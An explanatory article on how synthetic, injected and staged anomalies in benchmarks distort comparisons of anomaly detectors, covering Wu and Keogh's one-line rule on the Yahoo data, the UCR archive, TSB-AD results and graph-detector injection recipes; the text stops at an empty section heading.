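# Synthetic benchmarks and the illusion of progress in machine-learning anomaly detection

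## What does an anomaly detector do, and what makes a benchmark synthetic?

Anomaly detection is a branch of statistics and machine learning that deals with finding the few items in a dataset that do not fit the rest, such as a fraudulent card payment, a failing pump, an intruder's traffic on a company network or a scratched part on a production line. An anomaly detector gives each item (a payment, a minute of sensor readings, an image) a score for how unusual it is. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are test sets with known answers. Real anomalies are rare, and confirming them takes a lot of work, so the makers of many benchmarks simulate them, edit them into normal data or stage them. A new detector may then do well on these manufactured anomalies but no better than older methods on real ones. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh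 (2020) called apparent gains on flawed test sets the "illusion of progress".

### Scores, thresholds and training data

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Normal items follow a probability distribution with density p⁺(x), and anomalies are the items for which p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a small cut-off. Outside a few settings, such as some laws of physics, nobody knows p⁺, so a detector has to estimate from data either p⁺ or something that rises and falls with it. A typical anomaly score is s(x) = −log p(x), where p is the estimated density, so the score is high where data are sparse.

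A score only ranks items. To raise alarms, the operator also needs a threshold t, and treats every item with s(x) ≥ t as an anomaly. The right threshold depends on the consequences of an alarm. Ruff and colleagues contrast two cases. A fraud team that can check k alarms a day wants as many true frauds as possible among the top k, while a card company that blocks cards automatically has to limit how many honest customers it angers.

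An unusual value does not always warrant an alarm. In *From Benchmarks to Production*, Vautier, Caron and colleagues (2026) built a detector for the daily production forecasts of EDF, the French electricity producer. They point out that a rare value in these forecasts can be unimportant to operations if it lies only slightly outside the usual range. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025) argue that domain experts usually draw the line between normal and anomalous, and that they draw it differently in different applications.

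Detectors also differ in their training data. Unsupervised detectors train on unlabelled data, which may contain a few unnoticed anomalies. One-class detectors train on data believed to be entirely normal. Semi-supervised detectors also get a handful of labelled anomalies. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 detectors on 57 tabular datasets and found that labels for just 1% of the anomalies let most semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised one. If all the data is labelled, the task becomes ordinary classification, and the classifier risks missing any kind of anomaly that nobody had labelled.

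### The main families of detector

Distance methods look for isolated items. The k-nearest-neighbours detector (kNN) scores an item by its distance to its k-th closest neighbour in the training data.

Density methods score an item by how closely other items surround it. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around an item with the density around its neighbours. It can therefore detect an item just outside a tight cluster, even if the items in a looser cluster are farther from each other than this item is from the tight cluster.

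An isolation forest picks a random feature and a random split value, divides the items, and repeats this over many trees. Items that end up alone after only a few splits get high anomaly scores.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each item into a short code and then rebuilds the item from that code. After training on mostly normal data, it rebuilds normal items well and odd ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. Forecasting-based detectors for time series predict the next values from earlier ones and use the prediction error as the score.

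Each of these rules depends on an assumption about what anomalies look like. A forecaster is suited to sudden departures but may miss a slow drift that it can follow step by step. In ADBench's comparison, no unsupervised method was statistically better than the others overall. But in its controlled tests, as Röchner and colleagues recount, LOF did best on anomalies that deviate from their immediate surroundings, and kNN did best on anomalies far from all the data. The choice of anomalies in a test set therefore strongly affects which detector wins.

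### Measuring performance

Suppose a detector scores ten card payments, of which three are fraudulent.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Truth | fraud | honest | fraud | honest | honest | fraud | honest | honest | honest | honest |

With a threshold of 0.65, four payments trigger alarms and two of them are frauds. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 2/4 = 0.50. Recall, the share of anomalies found, is 2/3 ≈ 0.67. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.57. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 without changing the detector catches the last fraud but adds one more false alarm, and F1 rises to 0.67.

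Two other measures do not require a threshold. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random anomaly scores above a random normal item. The three frauds and seven honest payments form 21 pairs, and the fraud has the higher score in 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 of them, so ROC-AUC is 0.81. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is commonly computed by averaging the precision at each rank where a fraud appears (1/1, 2/3 and 3/6), which gives 0.72. Its chance level is the prevalence, the share of items that are anomalous. That is 0.3 here and far lower in most applications, so AUPRC values from different datasets are not directly comparable.

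AUPRC and ROC-AUC can favour different detectors. Röchner and colleagues recommend AUPRC where false alarms are a serious problem, as in intrusion detection, because it penalises normal items near the top of the list. They recommend ROC-AUC where missed cases are the main danger, as in medical diagnosis. Many time-series papers also apply point adjustment, a scoring rule that counts a whole anomalous stretch as found if the detector flags any point in it.

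### Where the anomalies in a test set come from

Ruff and colleagues sort benchmarks into three types: classification datasets in which certain classes are declared anomalous, datasets with generated anomalies, and "real-world" datasets with real anomalies labelled by a human expert. This is a good starting point, but five types describe the field better, because the "real-world" type mixes real and synthetic data. Their examples of it include Yahoo's collection of server measurements, which *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes as part real and part synthetic, and UNSW-NB15, a network dataset whose attacks came from a traffic generator in a laboratory.

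In a full simulation, a program generates both the normal data and the anomalies. In *MACRODATA*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) made 800 datasets this way. For one group, they drew points from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and kept the most likely 90% as normal. To get anomalies, they picked a cluster, stretched it along some of the features, drew points from it, and kept the points that fell outside the normal region.

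Injection starts from real data and edits it. *How to spot outliers* (2026) takes records from a financial risk system and applies eight kinds of edit, including a value that stops updating, a flipped sign and a number on the wrong scale. *MIMII-Agent* (2025) applies sound effects to recordings of healthy machines. The injection recipe is the exact procedure, with its parameters. An edit can leave a trace, such as a visible seam between edited and untouched values. A trace is a label leak if it reveals the anomaly without any understanding of what is wrong with it.

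Han and colleagues use a method that falls between these two types. They fit a statistical model to the normal part of a real dataset, discard the original anomalies, and draw new data from the model. For one kind of anomaly, they multiply the model's covariance (its spread) by five before drawing.

Class-based test sets contain only real items, so they are not synthetic. For their image and text datasets, Han and colleagues keep one class as normal and remove items from the others until those make up 5% of the total. The anomalies are therefore ordinary members of other classes, such as a ship among horses, rather than defective examples of the normal class. Ruff and colleagues warn that such a benchmark may never test for simple faults like added noise.

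Staged anomalies are real faults that someone causes on purpose. In *DiagDBench* (2026), a language model writes scripts that cause faults in a running database. An automatic check measures a normal workload before and after each script runs to confirm that the workload has slowed down or failed. The slowdown is real, but the designers still choose the fault and its severity.

Organic anomalies arose on their own in the recorded system, and people labelled them afterwards. The term comes from *BOND* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for finding odd nodes in graphs (networks of linked items). Organic labels are hard to get. EDF ran several annotation campaigns to label 6,931 days of forecasts, and found 376 anomalies. One BOND graph, built from Enron data, has 13,533 nodes and five labelled outliers. Ding and colleagues searched 627 million tables, mostly from GitHub and the open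 web, for columns with values such as "fraud" or "failure", and kept 790 datasets after filtering and manual inspection. Some of these may not be organic, since a table of simulated frauds uploaded to GitHub could pass the filters they describe.

A synthetic benchmark, then, is one whose anomalies somebody simulated, injected or staged.

### Why researchers use synthetic anomalies

Injecting anomalies is often the only option. The financial dataset in *How to spot outliers* contained no verified failures, so without injection there would have been no known anomalies to test a detector on. Injection also gives an exact label for each edited record, but the unedited records may still include real anomalies that nobody noticed.

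The scientific reason for using synthetic benchmarks is that they let researchers control properties that they can rarely vary in recorded data. Public datasets tend to mix several kinds of anomaly, which makes it hard to learn why a detector fails. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) built a large corpus of benchmarks in which they varied four properties: how difficult the individual anomalies are, how frequent they are, how tightly they cluster, and how many of the features are relevant.

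A simulator can also produce thousands of outliers, whereas in a graph with only five, a single miss lowers recall by 20 percentage points. Privacy is another reason to simulate data. EDF released its data only in anonymised form, and a bank cannot publish its customers' payments, though it can publish simulated ones.

### Three different complaints

Critics of synthetic benchmarks may be claiming that detectors score higher on synthetic anomalies than on real ones, that the ranking of detectors differs between the two, or that a new method's advantage disappears on real data. Each claim needs different evidence and has different consequences.

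Detectors often score higher on synthetic anomalies than on real ones. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that validation AUPRC on a mix of known and synthetic anomalies was always high, and usually perfect, while AUPRC on unknown anomalies could be low. This gap is a good reason not to promise a customer the benchmark score, but it does not make progress illusory. If an old detector scores 0.80 and a new one 0.90 on synthetic data, and they score 0.60 and 0.70 on real data, the synthetic test was too easy but measured the improvement correctly.

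A change in ranking is more serious, because people use benchmarks to choose between methods. Ding and colleagues ran the same 14 detectors on their simulated datasets, on class-based ones and on the 790 with real-world anomaly labels, setting aside 100 of the real-anomaly datasets and 100 of the class-based ones for a private leaderboard. They computed each detector's win rate, the share of its head-to-head comparisons with the others that it won. By ROC-AUC, the isolation forest and LOF both had a win rate of 0.50 on the real anomalies, and they were close on the class-based sets, at 0.51 and 0.52. On the simulated sets, however, LOF was far ahead, with a win rate of 0.65 against the isolation forest's 0.20.

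Rankings also change for reasons unrelated to whether the anomalies are real or synthetic. Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, compared seven detectors on datasets from the real-anomaly part of that collection, varying the selection of datasets, the detectors' settings, the metric and the random seed. Five of the seven detectors each came first in more than 10% of the set-ups. A detector's average rank typically moved by about 0.34 places, while only 1.51 places separated the best average from the worst. A small change in ranking between a synthetic and a real benchmark is therefore not evidence that the type of anomaly matters. But the isolation forest's average rank among the 14 detectors fell from 7.4 on real anomalies to 11.4 on simulated ones, a shift much too large to explain this way.

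The cause of the shift is less clear, because the normal data in the simulated datasets is simulated too. A comparison on images by Ruff and colleagues has the same problem, since its handwritten digits and factory photographs differ in far more than the origin of their anomalies. On the digits, a detector built on a generative adversarial network (a pair of networks, one producing fake data and the other trained to tell it from real data) beat a deep one-class detector on 12 of 15 artificial corruptions. On the photographs, which show manufactured goods with defects, the one-class detector won in 12 of 15 product categories.

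The most direct evidence of illusory progress is a lead on injected outliers that disappears on organic ones. Liu and colleagues tested DOMINANT, a graph autoencoder from 2019, alongside Radar, a simpler method from 2017 that uses no neural network. On a citation graph with injected outliers, DOMINANT's average ROC-AUC was 0.83 and Radar's was 0.65. On the five graphs with organic outliers that both could process, Radar scored higher on four. Two of the five have only five or six labelled outliers each, so the individual results are uncertain, but together they show no sign of DOMINANT's large lead.

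A benchmark built from organic or class-based data is not necessarily demanding, so gains on it may not reflect real progress either. Röchner and colleagues tested this with a trivial baseline, a very simple rule for checking whether a benchmark is hard. It scores each item by the share of its features that fall below the 5% or above the 95% quantile of the training data. On ADBench's 57 datasets, the rule ranked second of five detectors, behind one recent deep method and slightly ahead of the other three, though it did not differ significantly from any of them. Yet it cannot detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points.

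### Recorded data and live use

Even a benchmark with organic labels is a recording, and it may lack conditions that a detector faces in service. One such condition is drift, a change in what counts as normal. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a parking service whose processor use stayed between 0.22 and 0.52 of capacity until a software update. Afterwards it often dropped to zero and peaked near 1.0. A detector fitted to the earlier readings would raise repeated false alarms, because the new readings were normal for the updated software.

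The way researchers split a recording can hide this. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, Pendlebury and colleagues showed that ignoring time order when splitting data into training and test sets inflates reported performance. The detector can then train on data recorded after the data it is tested on.

Alarms also take up people's attention. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 45 false alarms a day if a detector checked each of the 4,515 series in EDF's thermal dataset daily. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) describes how engineers who receive constant alerts of this kind start to ignore the monitoring or switch it off. Vautier and colleagues therefore send EDF's experts only a short daily list of the highest-ranked cases.

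New kinds of anomaly also appear. In *Binary Anomaly Detection in Streaming IoT Traffic under Concept Drift* (2025), a classifier trained once on recorded traffic struggled with new anomalies after the data had drifted, while a continuously updated version recovered and kept its cumulative F1 well above 0.90. Setting an alarm threshold is also difficult without examples of future anomalies. *FLASH* (2026) notes that benchmarks for industrial inspection mostly set the threshold using real anomalies, which a factory installing a new detector often doesn't have yet.

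## Why could one line of code solve most of a standard time-series benchmark?

In 2020, most papers on time-series anomaly detection tested their methods on one or more of four public collections. Yahoo's partly synthetic collection of server measurements contains 367 series. The collection from Numenta, a technology company, includes server metrics, taxi demand, road traffic, Twitter mentions and a few artificial series. NASA's collection holds telemetry from the Curiosity rover on Mars and from a satellite that measures soil moisture. The fourth, known as OMNI or SMD, holds data from 28 machines at a large internet company. Wu and Keogh urged researchers to abandon all four and to discount papers that relied on them.

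Their main complaint was that many of the problems are too easy, which they illustrate with an analogy. A neural network that tells two mosquito species apart in photographs with 97.8% accuracy is impressive. But if somebody then did it perfectly with one line of code, people would suspect a trick, such as one species having been saved as JPEG files and the other as GIF files. The network might still be good, but its accuracy on those photographs would no longer be evidence of that.

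The file format in this story leaks the labels. Most of what Wu and Keogh found in the time series is more ordinary. The anomalies are odd values, as they should be, but they are so large or abrupt that a very crude rule can detect them.

### The one-line rule

Wu and Keogh call a problem trivial if one line of basic MATLAB code solves it. The line may use simple operations such as the mean, maximum, standard deviation or difference between consecutive values, but not a ready-made learning algorithm such as k-means clustering. They concede that this definition is rough. MATLAB allows nested expressions, so one line can combine what would otherwise be two or three, and it can contain constants that a user would have to learn from training data. Somebody also has to think of the line, although they came up with most of theirs in a few seconds.

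For the Yahoo data they used one general rule. Let d be the size of the jump from one reading to the next. The rule flags a reading if

d > u × (moving mean of d) + c × (moving standard deviation of d) + b

The moving mean and deviation cover a window of k jumps around the current one. The switch u is 0 or 1, c sets the weight of the local variability, and b is a constant offset. A second version keeps the sign of the jump, so it responds to rises but not to falls. When u and c are both zero, the rule is a fixed cut-off on the size of the jump.

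In an invented series of eleven readings, a server's load stays near 20, jumps to 28 for no known reason, and then starts to swing between 20 and 28 because of a scheduled job. The readings are 20, 21, 20, 21, 28, 27, 28, 20, 28, 20 and 28. The operators label only the unexplained jump as an anomaly. A fixed cut-off on the change between consecutive readings fails because the anomalous jump is 7 and the normal swings are 8, so any cut-off low enough to catch the anomaly also flags all four swings. The table shows the full rule run on this series with k = 5 and u, c and b all set to 1.

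| Reading | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th | 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 21 | 20 | 21 | 28 | 27 | 28 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 28 |
| Jump | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Threshold | 2.0 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Flag | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |

At the fifth reading, the window contains the jumps 1, 1, 7, 1 and 1. Their mean is 2.2 and their standard deviation is 2.7, so the threshold is 2.2 + 2.7 + 1 = 5.9, and the jump of 7 exceeds it. In the later stretch the neighbouring jumps are large too, which lifts the threshold above 8. (Near the ends of the series the window simply contains fewer jumps.)

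The rule works here because its settings suit the series. With c = 2, the threshold at the fifth reading would be 8.6 and the rule would miss the anomaly. With c = 0, it would catch the anomaly but also flag two of the normal swings.

### The Yahoo results

Yahoo's collection has four parts. R-bloggers' *A new open source data set for anomaly detection* describes the collection as real traffic to Yahoo services along with some synthetic data, in series of 741 to 1,680 observations. The documentation of an R package that distributes the data lists *A1Benchmark* as real-world and *A2Benchmark* and *A4Benchmark* as synthetic. A3 is also synthetic. Wu and Keogh searched by brute force for settings that would solve each series, and found them for 316 of the 367, or 86.1%.

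| Part | Origin | Series | Solved with a fixed cut-off on jumps | Solved with the moving terms | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | real | 67 | 30 | 14 | 44 (66%) |
| A2 | synthetic | 100 | 40 | 57 | 97 (97%) |
| A3 | synthetic | 100 | 84 | 14 | 98 (98%) |
| A4 | synthetic | 100 | 39 | 38 | 77 (77%) |

The rule solved 272 of the 300 synthetic series (91%) and 66% of the real ones, a gap too large to be chance. However, the result on A4 alone is not clearly different from the result on the real series, and the fixed cut-off did slightly better on the real series (45%) than on A2 or A4. So the synthetic series are not uniformly easier. They are easier mostly when the rule can adapt to local variability, probably because generated signals are regular enough for a jump to stand out from its surroundings.

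The 23 unsolved real series may not all be difficult. Some labels in A1 look wrong, and no sensible rule can match wrong labels. In one series, part of a flat line is labeled an anomaly, but a detection slightly further along the same line counts as a false alarm. Wu and Keogh suspect that 86.1% is about as close to perfect as anyone can get on this collection.

### The objection that the rule was fitted to the answers

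The search for k, c and b ran separately on each series and used the known labels. An operator with a new series has no labels, so 86.1% is not a detection rate to expect in practice.

Wu and Keogh anticipated a version of this objection. They reply that most detectors have parameters, that deep ones often have ten or more, and that their results on an example from the server data did not depend much on the exact value. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the rule has parameters at all, but not to the complaint that they chose the parameters after seeing the labels. That choice also makes it hard to accept their comparison with published detectors at face value. They compare the rule with a 2019 system by Qiu and colleagues, which combines convolutional and recurrent networks with a third network that generates extra training examples. That system reached an accuracy above 0.90 on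 part of the Yahoo data, but it had to learn its settings, whereas the one-line rule was given the best available ones.

But the argument holds without the comparison. For each of the 316 series, some threshold on jumps separates the labelled anomalies from everything else, so a high score on such a series is no evidence that a detector can do more than detect jumps. Fitting the rule to the labels is a legitimate way to show this because the conclusion is about the data.

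Paparrizos, Kang and colleagues (2022) argue in *TSB-UAD*, a large benchmark suite for single-channel series, that a simple method would be worth having if it did well on all the easy datasets without a brute-force search. They add that users should want to know if a sophisticated detector succeeds on hard series but fails on easy ones. On this view, a benchmark should still include easy series, alongside harder ones.

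Anomalies in recorded data can also be trivial to find. Wu and Keogh estimate that in about half of the NASA examples, the anomaly differs from the normal values by many orders of magnitude. In others, a varying signal suddenly becomes constant, and a check for three identical values in a row finds the anomaly. They rate perhaps 10% of the NASA examples as mildly challenging, and say that decade-old methods can handle even those.

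### Too many anomalies, wrong labels and late failures

Wu and Keogh found three more flaws, and their examples come mostly from real recordings.

Some test series contain far too many anomalous points. In three of the NASA series, more than half of the test data is one continuous stretch labelled as an anomaly, and in about a dozen others the share is at least a third. At that density the task is closer to ordinary classification. Several anomalies in one series also make the score hard to interpret. Suppose a weakening pump spoils a batch every night for ten nights, and one detector catches only the first event while another catches only the last. The first detector could save all ten batches and the second only one, but a count of detected anomalies gives both the same score.

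The second of these flaws is wrong or missing labels, and Numenta's record of New York taxi demand is the clearest case. It has five labelled anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh plotted the data and found at least seven more events that deserve a label just as much, including Independence Day, Labor Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict officers over the death of Eric Garner. They also think the anomaly attributed to the marathon came from the clocks changing on the same day. A detector that found only the unlabelled events would score zero, even though it had found real disturbances. Dozens of papers have compared detectors on this series.

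Even in recorded data, the point where the recording stops can leak the labels. In the real part of the Yahoo data, the last anomaly tends to fall near the end of the series. This makes sense for machines that run until they break, since there is often nothing to record afterwards. But it means that a detector that ignores the readings and always flags the last point has an excellent chance of success.

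So real-world data can still be mislabeled. If anything, a label is easier to get right when the designer inserted the anomaly, provided the rest of the series contains no others.

### The UCR archive

To replace the four collections, Wu and Keogh built the UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive, named after their university, the University of California, Riverside. They wrote to hundreds of research groups asking for data but received none. The archive nevertheless has 250 series from medicine, sport, insect studies, industry, robotics and other fields.

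Every test series in the archive has exactly one anomaly, and the user knows this. A detector therefore needs no alarm threshold. It only has to return the most likely location, and its score is the share of series it gets right. Because every series has an anomaly, the archive doesn't test whether a detector avoids false alarms when there is no anomaly, which Wu and Keogh say researchers should evaluate separately.

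Some of the anomalies occurred naturally, and outside evidence supports their labels. One series records a patient's pulse as a pressure signal, and its anomaly is hard to see. An electrocardiogram made at the same time shows one abnormal heartbeat at that point. The electrocardiogram would have been too easy a test, so it was used only to label the pressure signal.

Other anomalies are injected, and the best-known example is a footstep. A person with an uneven walk stepped on a force plate, a device that measures pressure from the feet. The right foot's steps were nearly normal, while the left foot's were weak and tentative. Wu and Keogh took the right foot's record and replaced one randomly chosen step with the corresponding left step, shifted by half a cycle. The result looks as if the person felt a sudden spasm in the leg.

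This method avoids the most obvious traces of editing. The inserted step was measured from the same person on the same equipment, so its noise and units match the rest of the data. The person also changed pace when turning round at the end of the plate, and the designers made sure that such turns appear in both the training and the test data so that a detector would not mistake them for anomalies. Nine out of ten volunteers could find the anomaly after careful inspection. However, all the evidence for plausibility is visual, and a person looking at a plot could miss a small statistical irregularity at the joins that a neural network would pick up.

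Wu and Keogh deliberately included a few trivial series in their replacement benchmark, the UCR Anomaly Archive, because some real anomalies are easy to detect. For example, some industrial software writes −9999 for a missing value, and a working detector ought to flag that.

### Objections to the archive, and TSB-AD

In *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), Liu and Paparrizos object that most of the archive's anomalies are artificial. They also consider its rule of exactly one anomaly per series unrepresentative, since nearly all the earlier real-world datasets have more than one per series. They argue that the rule may also create new labelling errors, because a series can contain other suspicious stretches that the designers left unlabelled. Finally, they reject triviality as a sufficient reason to drop a dataset, since sophisticated methods often fail on the simple cases.

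Having only one anomaly per series may also favor one family of detectors. The matrix profile, which Keogh helped to develop, cuts a series into short windows and scores each window by its distance to the most similar other window. A unique anomaly gets a high score, but an anomaly that recurs gets lower scores because each instance closely matches another. Paparrizos and colleagues show this with two datasets. On electrocardiograms with an average of almost 200 abnormal stretches per series, the matrix profile had an average ROC-AUC of 0.58, while NORMA, a detector that first works out the normal pattern and then measures the distance from it, had 0.95. On MGAB, a set of simulated chaotic signals with ten scattered anomalies each, the matrix profile scored 0.91 and NORMA 0.55. On the UCR series, the matrix profile had the highest score of the twelve methods tested, at 0.90, but NORMA was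 close behind at 0.88.

Liu and Paparrizos built their own collection, TSB-AD, by cleaning up existing datasets. It contains 1,070 series from 40 datasets, of which 870 have a single channel and 200 have several. Four people inspected the series for the known flaws. The cleaning removed 108 of Yahoo's 367 series, 30 of Numenta's 58, 38 of NASA's 81 multichannel series, and even 22 of the 250 in the UCR archive. To keep Yahoo and UCR from dominating the results, the final test uses only a sample of each.

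Liu and Paparrizos also used detectors to check the labels. The labels passed if at least one detector found the labelled anomalies with no misses or false alarms. They removed a series if every detector failed and similar patterns appeared elsewhere in it without a label. This is a sensible way to find inconsistent labels, but it puts anomalies that no current detector can find under more scrutiny than the rest. For single-channel series extracted from multichannel datasets, they also kept only those on which some detector scored in the top 40%. The collection may therefore have too few of the anomalies that new methods are needed to find.

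### Simple and deep detectors on TSB-AD

The 2024 TSB-AD results gave little support to the idea that deep learning had overtaken older methods. Liu and Paparrizos scored detectors with VUS-PR, a relative of AUPRC that gives partial credit to alarms just outside a labelled anomaly. They chose it over point adjustment, which favours noisy scores. On single-channel series, Sub-PCA had the best average, 0.42. It summarises windows of the series by a few main patterns and scores how badly each window fits them. KShapeAD, which groups windows by shape, averaged 0.40, and MOMENT, a large network pre-trained on many time series, averaged 0.39 after fine-tuning. The best ordinary neural network averaged 0.36. The Anomaly Transformer, a deep detector designed for this task, came last of 32 with 0.12.

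Liu and Paparrizos ran the main experiments only once, so a lead of one or two hundredths means little. On the multichannel series, classical PCA and two neural networks (a convolutional forecaster and OmniAnomaly) all averaged 0.31. MOMENT's result may also be inflated, because its pre-training data included anomaly-detection datasets. On a subset that its developers had kept out of training, the fine-tuned version's score fell from 0.39 to 0.14, while KShapeAD's fell only from 0.40 to 0.32.

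Scores differ greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. The table gives VUS-PR for six of the 32 detectors on four of the datasets. MITDB contains heartbeats recorded from patients, and SMD is the server collection.

| Detector | All single-channel series | Yahoo (mostly synthetic) | UCR (mostly injected) | MITDB (real) | SMD (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-PCA | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
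| KShapeAD | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| MOMENT, fine-tuned | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Matrix profile | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| CNN forecaster | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| TimesFM forecaster | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

The detector with the best overall average does badly on Yahoo, the collection that one line of code could mostly solve. TimesFM, a pre-trained forecasting model, leads on Yahoo but is nearly useless on the UCR archive. The length of the anomalies probably explains much of this. Anomalies last 2.5 readings on average in Yahoo and about 200 in UCR. A model that forecasts one step ahead makes a large error at a sudden spike, but during a long anomaly it starts to predict from anomalous readings.

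The rankings from the two synthetic-heavy collections are thus completely different. On both UCR and MITDB, however, KShapeAD, the matrix profile and Sub-PCA come first, second and third, and the other three detectors do poorly. This is a point in favour of the UCR archive, because its ranking is much the same as that from a collection of recorded heartbeats, even though most of its anomalies are injected. But the UCR ranking would be a poor guide to how detectors perform on the servers in SMD, where KShapeAD and the matrix profile come last.

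### Do rankings carry over from synthetic to real series?

Lai, Zha and colleagues made a more deliberate comparison in *Revisiting Time Series Outlier Detection* (2021). They defined five types of anomaly. Two affect single points, whose values can be extreme for the whole series or only for their neighbourhood. The other three affect whole stretches, which can have the wrong shape, rhythm or trend. They generated 35 datasets from sine waves and combinations of these anomalies, chose four multichannel datasets from real applications (card fraud, attacks on servers, drinking water and space weather), and ran nine algorithms.

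Lai and colleagues found that classical methods generally beat deep ones on the synthetic sets and on three of the four real ones. The exception was the server-attack data, where a recurrent network came first with an F1 of only 0.046. They left a generative adversarial network out of the final table because it found no anomalies in the real data.

The ranking of individual methods was less stable. Methods that look for unusual windows, including the matrix profile, did best on synthetic anomalies of rhythm and trend. The matrix profile's success did not carry over to the real data, where it was weak on every set. Its F1 score was 0.17 on the space-weather data, against 0.58 for an isolation forest, and 0.07 on the water data, against 0.39. The number of channels may partly explain the gap, because the synthetic series with a single type of anomaly had one channel and the real series had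 many.

One synthetic result also depended on how the anomalies were injected. Autoregression, which predicts each value as a weighted sum of the last few, came first on anomalies of shape. This was unexpected because it scores one point at a time. Lai and colleagues explain that they had made the anomalous shapes from square waves, whose sharp corners each look like a misplaced point. With smoother anomalous shapes, autoregression might not have come first.

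In TSB-UAD, the top-ranked method depended on how the anomalies were constructed. Paparrizos and colleagues made two large sets of new test data. For one, they used the class-based approach, joining examples from classification datasets into long series. For the other, they altered existing anomaly datasets, for example by adding noise, flipping a stretch or inserting a flat section. The matrix profile had the best average rank on the first set, at 1.18 (1 would mean first place every time), and NORMA had the best on the second, at 1.48. Both leads were statistically significant.

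The researchers trace the contradiction to their own sampling. In the strung-together series, they had used only one or two examples from each anomalous class but about twenty from each normal class. A normal window therefore nearly always had a close match elsewhere in the series, while an anomalous one rarely did, and the matrix profile measures exactly this difference. On 18 previously published datasets, weighted equally, no method was significantly better than the rest, and the matrix profile was no longer near the top.

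Synthetic data can also influence results on real series through the detectors' settings. *Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (Schmidl, Wenig and Papenbrock, 2022) is one of the largest comparisons in the field, with 71 algorithms chosen from 158. According to the blogger shenxiangzhuang, it covered 976 datasets and found that deep learning was not yet competitive and that no single method was best for everything. But Liu and Paparrizos point out that the study tuned its algorithms only on synthetic data and then used those settings throughout. This gives an advantage to detectors whose best settings on synthetic series happen to suit real ones, which is little evidence that they are better designed.

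They add that the study in effect penalised algorithms that crashed or ran out of time. In TimeEval's *Experiment result analysis on the GutenTAG datasets*, a notebook on the project's synthetic series, one deep detector, EncDec-AD, completed only 17 of 187 runs, with 131 timeouts and 39 errors. When Liu and Paparrizos instead tuned each method on a separate 15% of every dataset, two neural networks did better on multichannel series than k-means clustering, which had come out ahead in the earlier study. The datasets and the measure also changed, so the new ranking can't be attributed to tuning alone.

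Wenig, Schmidl and Papenbrock used synthetic data for a narrower purpose in *Anomaly Detectors for Multivariate Time Series* (2024). On 14 popular multichannel collections, detectors that consider all the channels of a series together mostly failed to beat detectors that treat each channel separately, although in principle they should. The single-channel detectors had consistently better ROC-AUC and, on average, better AUPRC. They also produced results for 92% of the series, compared with 64% for the multichannel detectors, many of which crashed or ran out of memory.

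The comparison was somewhat uneven because Wenig and colleagues recorded only the best score in each group for each series. The single-channel group had up to 21 attempts, from seven algorithms and three ways of combining the channels, while the multichannel group had six. Even so, it was unclear whether the multichannel detectors were bad or the anomalies in these collections could be found without them.

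To find out, the researchers generated 60 series called CoMuT, in which several channels normally jump at the same moments. In an anomaly, one channel breaks the pattern, for instance by jumping 40 steps too late. Each channel looks normal by itself, and only the relation between the channels is wrong. Multichannel detectors clearly outperformed single-channel ones on these series. The two versions of k-means give the cleanest comparison because the algorithm is otherwise the same. On CoMuT, the single-channel version had an average AUPRC of 0.016 and the multichannel version 0.622. On the server collection, the scores were 0.381 and 0.506, and on most of the other collections they were nearly equal.

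The order of the two families therefore reversed on synthetic data, but this does not predict results in practice, because the designers chose an anomaly that one family cannot detect. They established that multichannel detectors have an ability that the popular collections hardly test. Finding out how often real machines fail in this way would require recorded faults.

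## Why do graph detectors find injected anomalies and miss real ones?

The nodes of a graph, such as papers joined by citations or users joined by friendships, usually have attributes as well as links. A paper's attributes might be the words it contains, encoded as a vector of numbers. Graph detectors look for nodes that do not fit in, such as fraudsters, spammers or hacked devices. Few public graphs come with confirmed anomalies, so researchers usually inject some into a graph that has none labelled.

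Most evaluations with injected graph anomalies use the same recipe, which comes from the 2019 paper that introduced DOMINANT. *Unsupervised Graph Outlier Detection* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists eleven works that rely on it and shows that it leaks the labels in two ways. Both leaks are unintended by-products of editing the graph, whereas most of the easy anomalies in the time-series collections were simply very large.

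### The standard recipe

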